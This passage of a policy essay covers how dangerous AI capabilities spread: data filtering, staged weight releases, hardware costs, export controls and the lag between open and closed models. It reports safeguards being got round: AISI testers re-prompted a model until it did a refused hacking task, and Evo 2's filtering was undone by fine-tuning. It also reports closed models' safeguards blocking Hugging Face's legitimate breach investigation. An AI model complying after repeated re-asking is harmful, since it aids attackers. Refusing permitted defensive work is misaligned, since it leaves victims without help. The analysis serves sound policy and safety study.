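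Later work suggests that developers can make relearning harder still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a model on filtered text but repeatedly interrupted the training with steps that made it worse at predicting medical papers. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. That could matter a lot if text is the main bottleneck. The method can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

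The evidence for models that work with genetic or protein sequences is less clear. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left certain viruses out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those viruses. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so nobody can say how much the filtering achieved.

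Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out of training text than dangerous biology. Knowledge about dangerous viruses comes from a small part of the text, while finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3, one of the best open models at hacking, from the same base model as its predecessor. All of the improvement came from later training, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, and that training included practice at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Filtering the base model's training text would therefore probably not have prevented the improvement.

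The filters developers use can also be much broader and simpler than the experimental ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and lists detection of individual harms as future work.

Another objection is that censors can use the same methods. *Position* (2026) notes that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model's training data, and that a more sophisticated one can remove a viewpoint. Someone who alters widely used public data could also affect other companies' models without those companies knowing. A government like China's would have an obvious use for these methods. Publishing what a filter removes would make such abuse easier to catch, but for weapons knowledge it would also give anyone seeking that knowledge a reading list, and O'Brien and colleagues did not publish what their filter removed.

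### Releasing a model in stages

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Until then, Axios reported, only selected security partners could use the model, in environments that Z.ai controlled. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and the weights leaked within a week. Letting partners use a model without giving them the weights avoids that risk.

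The extra work on safeguards was probably less valuable than the partners' head start. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified the model once the weights were public. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again until it complied (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

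Two weeks is also a short time to fix security flaws. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. Maintainers of the affected software would have to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it.

A developer could combine staged access with filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer can train the missing knowledge back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, but that doing so would be expensive for an outsider. The developer could then publish the filtered version and offer the full one to vetted laboratories as a hosted service. It would need to protect the full version's weights as it would those of any other closed model.

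The American government has so far concentrated on closed models. Its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### After the weights are public

Removing a published model from the main hosting sites would probably put off casual users. Making companies liable for the models they use would probably soon change which models banks and software companies run, much as the DVD rulings kept copying products off the market. Neither measure would do much to stop a criminal who has a copy and is already breaking more serious laws.

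### What it takes to run a 765 GB model

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read the weights involved. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 GB at one byte each, but it uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The selection changes from token to token, so all 753 billion have to be stored where the computer can read them quickly.

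A good solid-state drive in a home computer reads about 7 GB per second. At that speed, reading the 40 GB needed for each token would take nearly six seconds, and a 500-token answer, roughly a page, would take about 48 minutes. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, reads its memory several hundred times faster but holds only 141 GB. Six H200s could hold the 765 GB model, with some memory left for the conversation. Renting them at the assumed $3 an hour each would cost $18 an hour, which would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang.

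Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Pirate Face lists a model with 27 billion weights at 56 GB and a compressed version at 12 GB, small enough for many home graphics cards. If the 765 GB model could be halved in size, it would fit on three H200s. But it may already be partly compressed, so it might not shrink as much as the smaller model did.

Small models also keep getting better. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone who can't run today's largest model at home may therefore be able to run something as good next year.

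Renting is also getting cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

### Controlling chips and rented computing

Chips are easier to control than files because nobody can easily copy them. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and when customs officers seize a chip, they take it out of circulation. But Chinese companies could still use American chips by renting time in data centers abroad.

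A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close that gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, wrote that the rule would stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The limit also covers companies based in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule adds together the computing of linked data centers, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the limit.

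The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

Running one copy of the 765 GB model takes six H200s, less than 1% of that. The rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting enough computing to run a leaked or published model, and it doesn't apply to criminals in most other countries. It targets much larger users, such as companies training new models or serving millions of customers.

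Earlier controls on chip exports had gaps. After the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader rule, Chinese companies may have bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). A year later, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licenses to supply such subsidiaries. But the government also loosened its policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China. In January 2026, it began deciding license applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained.

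The November rule tightened controls on chips but removed AI model weights from the export control list. BIS had added the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025, as part of the broader rule that the government never enforced. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, so it is too early to know whether the new rule works.

### Why an ability spreads without the file

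Perfectly securing one model would not stop other companies from training similar ones, because they have many of the same published methods and much of the same public text. They can also imitate a closed model by distillation, or training on its outputs, which requires an account but not the weights. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

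The lag between open and closed models roughly shows how long an ability stays contained. Researchers measure it by finding the earlier closed model that did about as well as the best current open model. AISI did this for hacking, using short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests of general ability, and later a similar index for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compared tests with public questions to tests with private ones.

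| Measurement | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

Open models lag further behind on private tests, which may mean that some of their developers train for the public ones. If so, the public tests could slightly understate the lag. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one public hacking test, but GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's broader index.

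A model can also be far behind the leaders and still be dangerous. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes tests that the British institute and its American counterpart ran on Moonshot's model in July 2026. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never got full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was undefended and vulnerable by design, so this doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company.

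### Is a few months' delay worth having?

The case for delay is that it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a chance for people who protect computer systems to use the best closed models before similar ones are available without safeguards. Defenders may already be doing this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a closed model that is very good at finding them.

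But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Firefox's developers publish fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He takes this as a reason not to publish dangerous models. It also means a two-week delay may not help the hospital much.

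History gives some support for trying to delay the spread of AI models. American export rules kept strong encryption out of foreign browsers for about five years, even though PGP was free to download. However, the delay mostly affected people who used whatever came with their computer, and someone planning a cyberattack is more like the PGP users, who sought out the software they wanted. Holding back a model before release should work better, because even a determined person has nothing to download, but past bans offer few examples to check this against.

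Critics of restrictions argue that they mainly burden lawful users, including people defending against cyberattacks. Their best recent evidence comes from Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026. The company tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Researchers also need open weights for some kinds of safety work, and companies can run open models without sending their data to anyone.

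Older cases support this side too. Italy's blocks on pirated football streams cut off a convent and a car mechanic, while many pirates moved to new addresses. American rules required weak encryption for foreigners, which later put American websites at risk. The order against Fable 5 took the model away from every American customer, although it targeted foreigners.

These are good arguments against badly aimed bans, but much weaker arguments against a company waiting before it publishes its weights. Hugging Face's experience also mainly shows a problem with safeguards that didn't distinguish victims from attackers. A closed model with looser safeguards for vetted security teams could have done the same job if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack.

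Some people also think the danger is exaggerated. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed to early tests of other open models, such as Kimi K3, that suggested less cause for alarm. OpenAI competes with open models, so it has a reason to stress their risks. But Kimi K3's result is only partly reassuring. It completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, whereas GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, had averaged just 11 of the steps.

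Withholding a model contains its abilities only until a competitor releases an equally good one. If that happens after two months, a developer that waits a year loses customers for the other ten months without containing anything. Few companies will do that voluntarily, so a long delay would need rules that cover all of them, including those in China. Even without such rules, chip controls might lengthen the time competitors need to catch up, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open models and need computing power to train the next ones.
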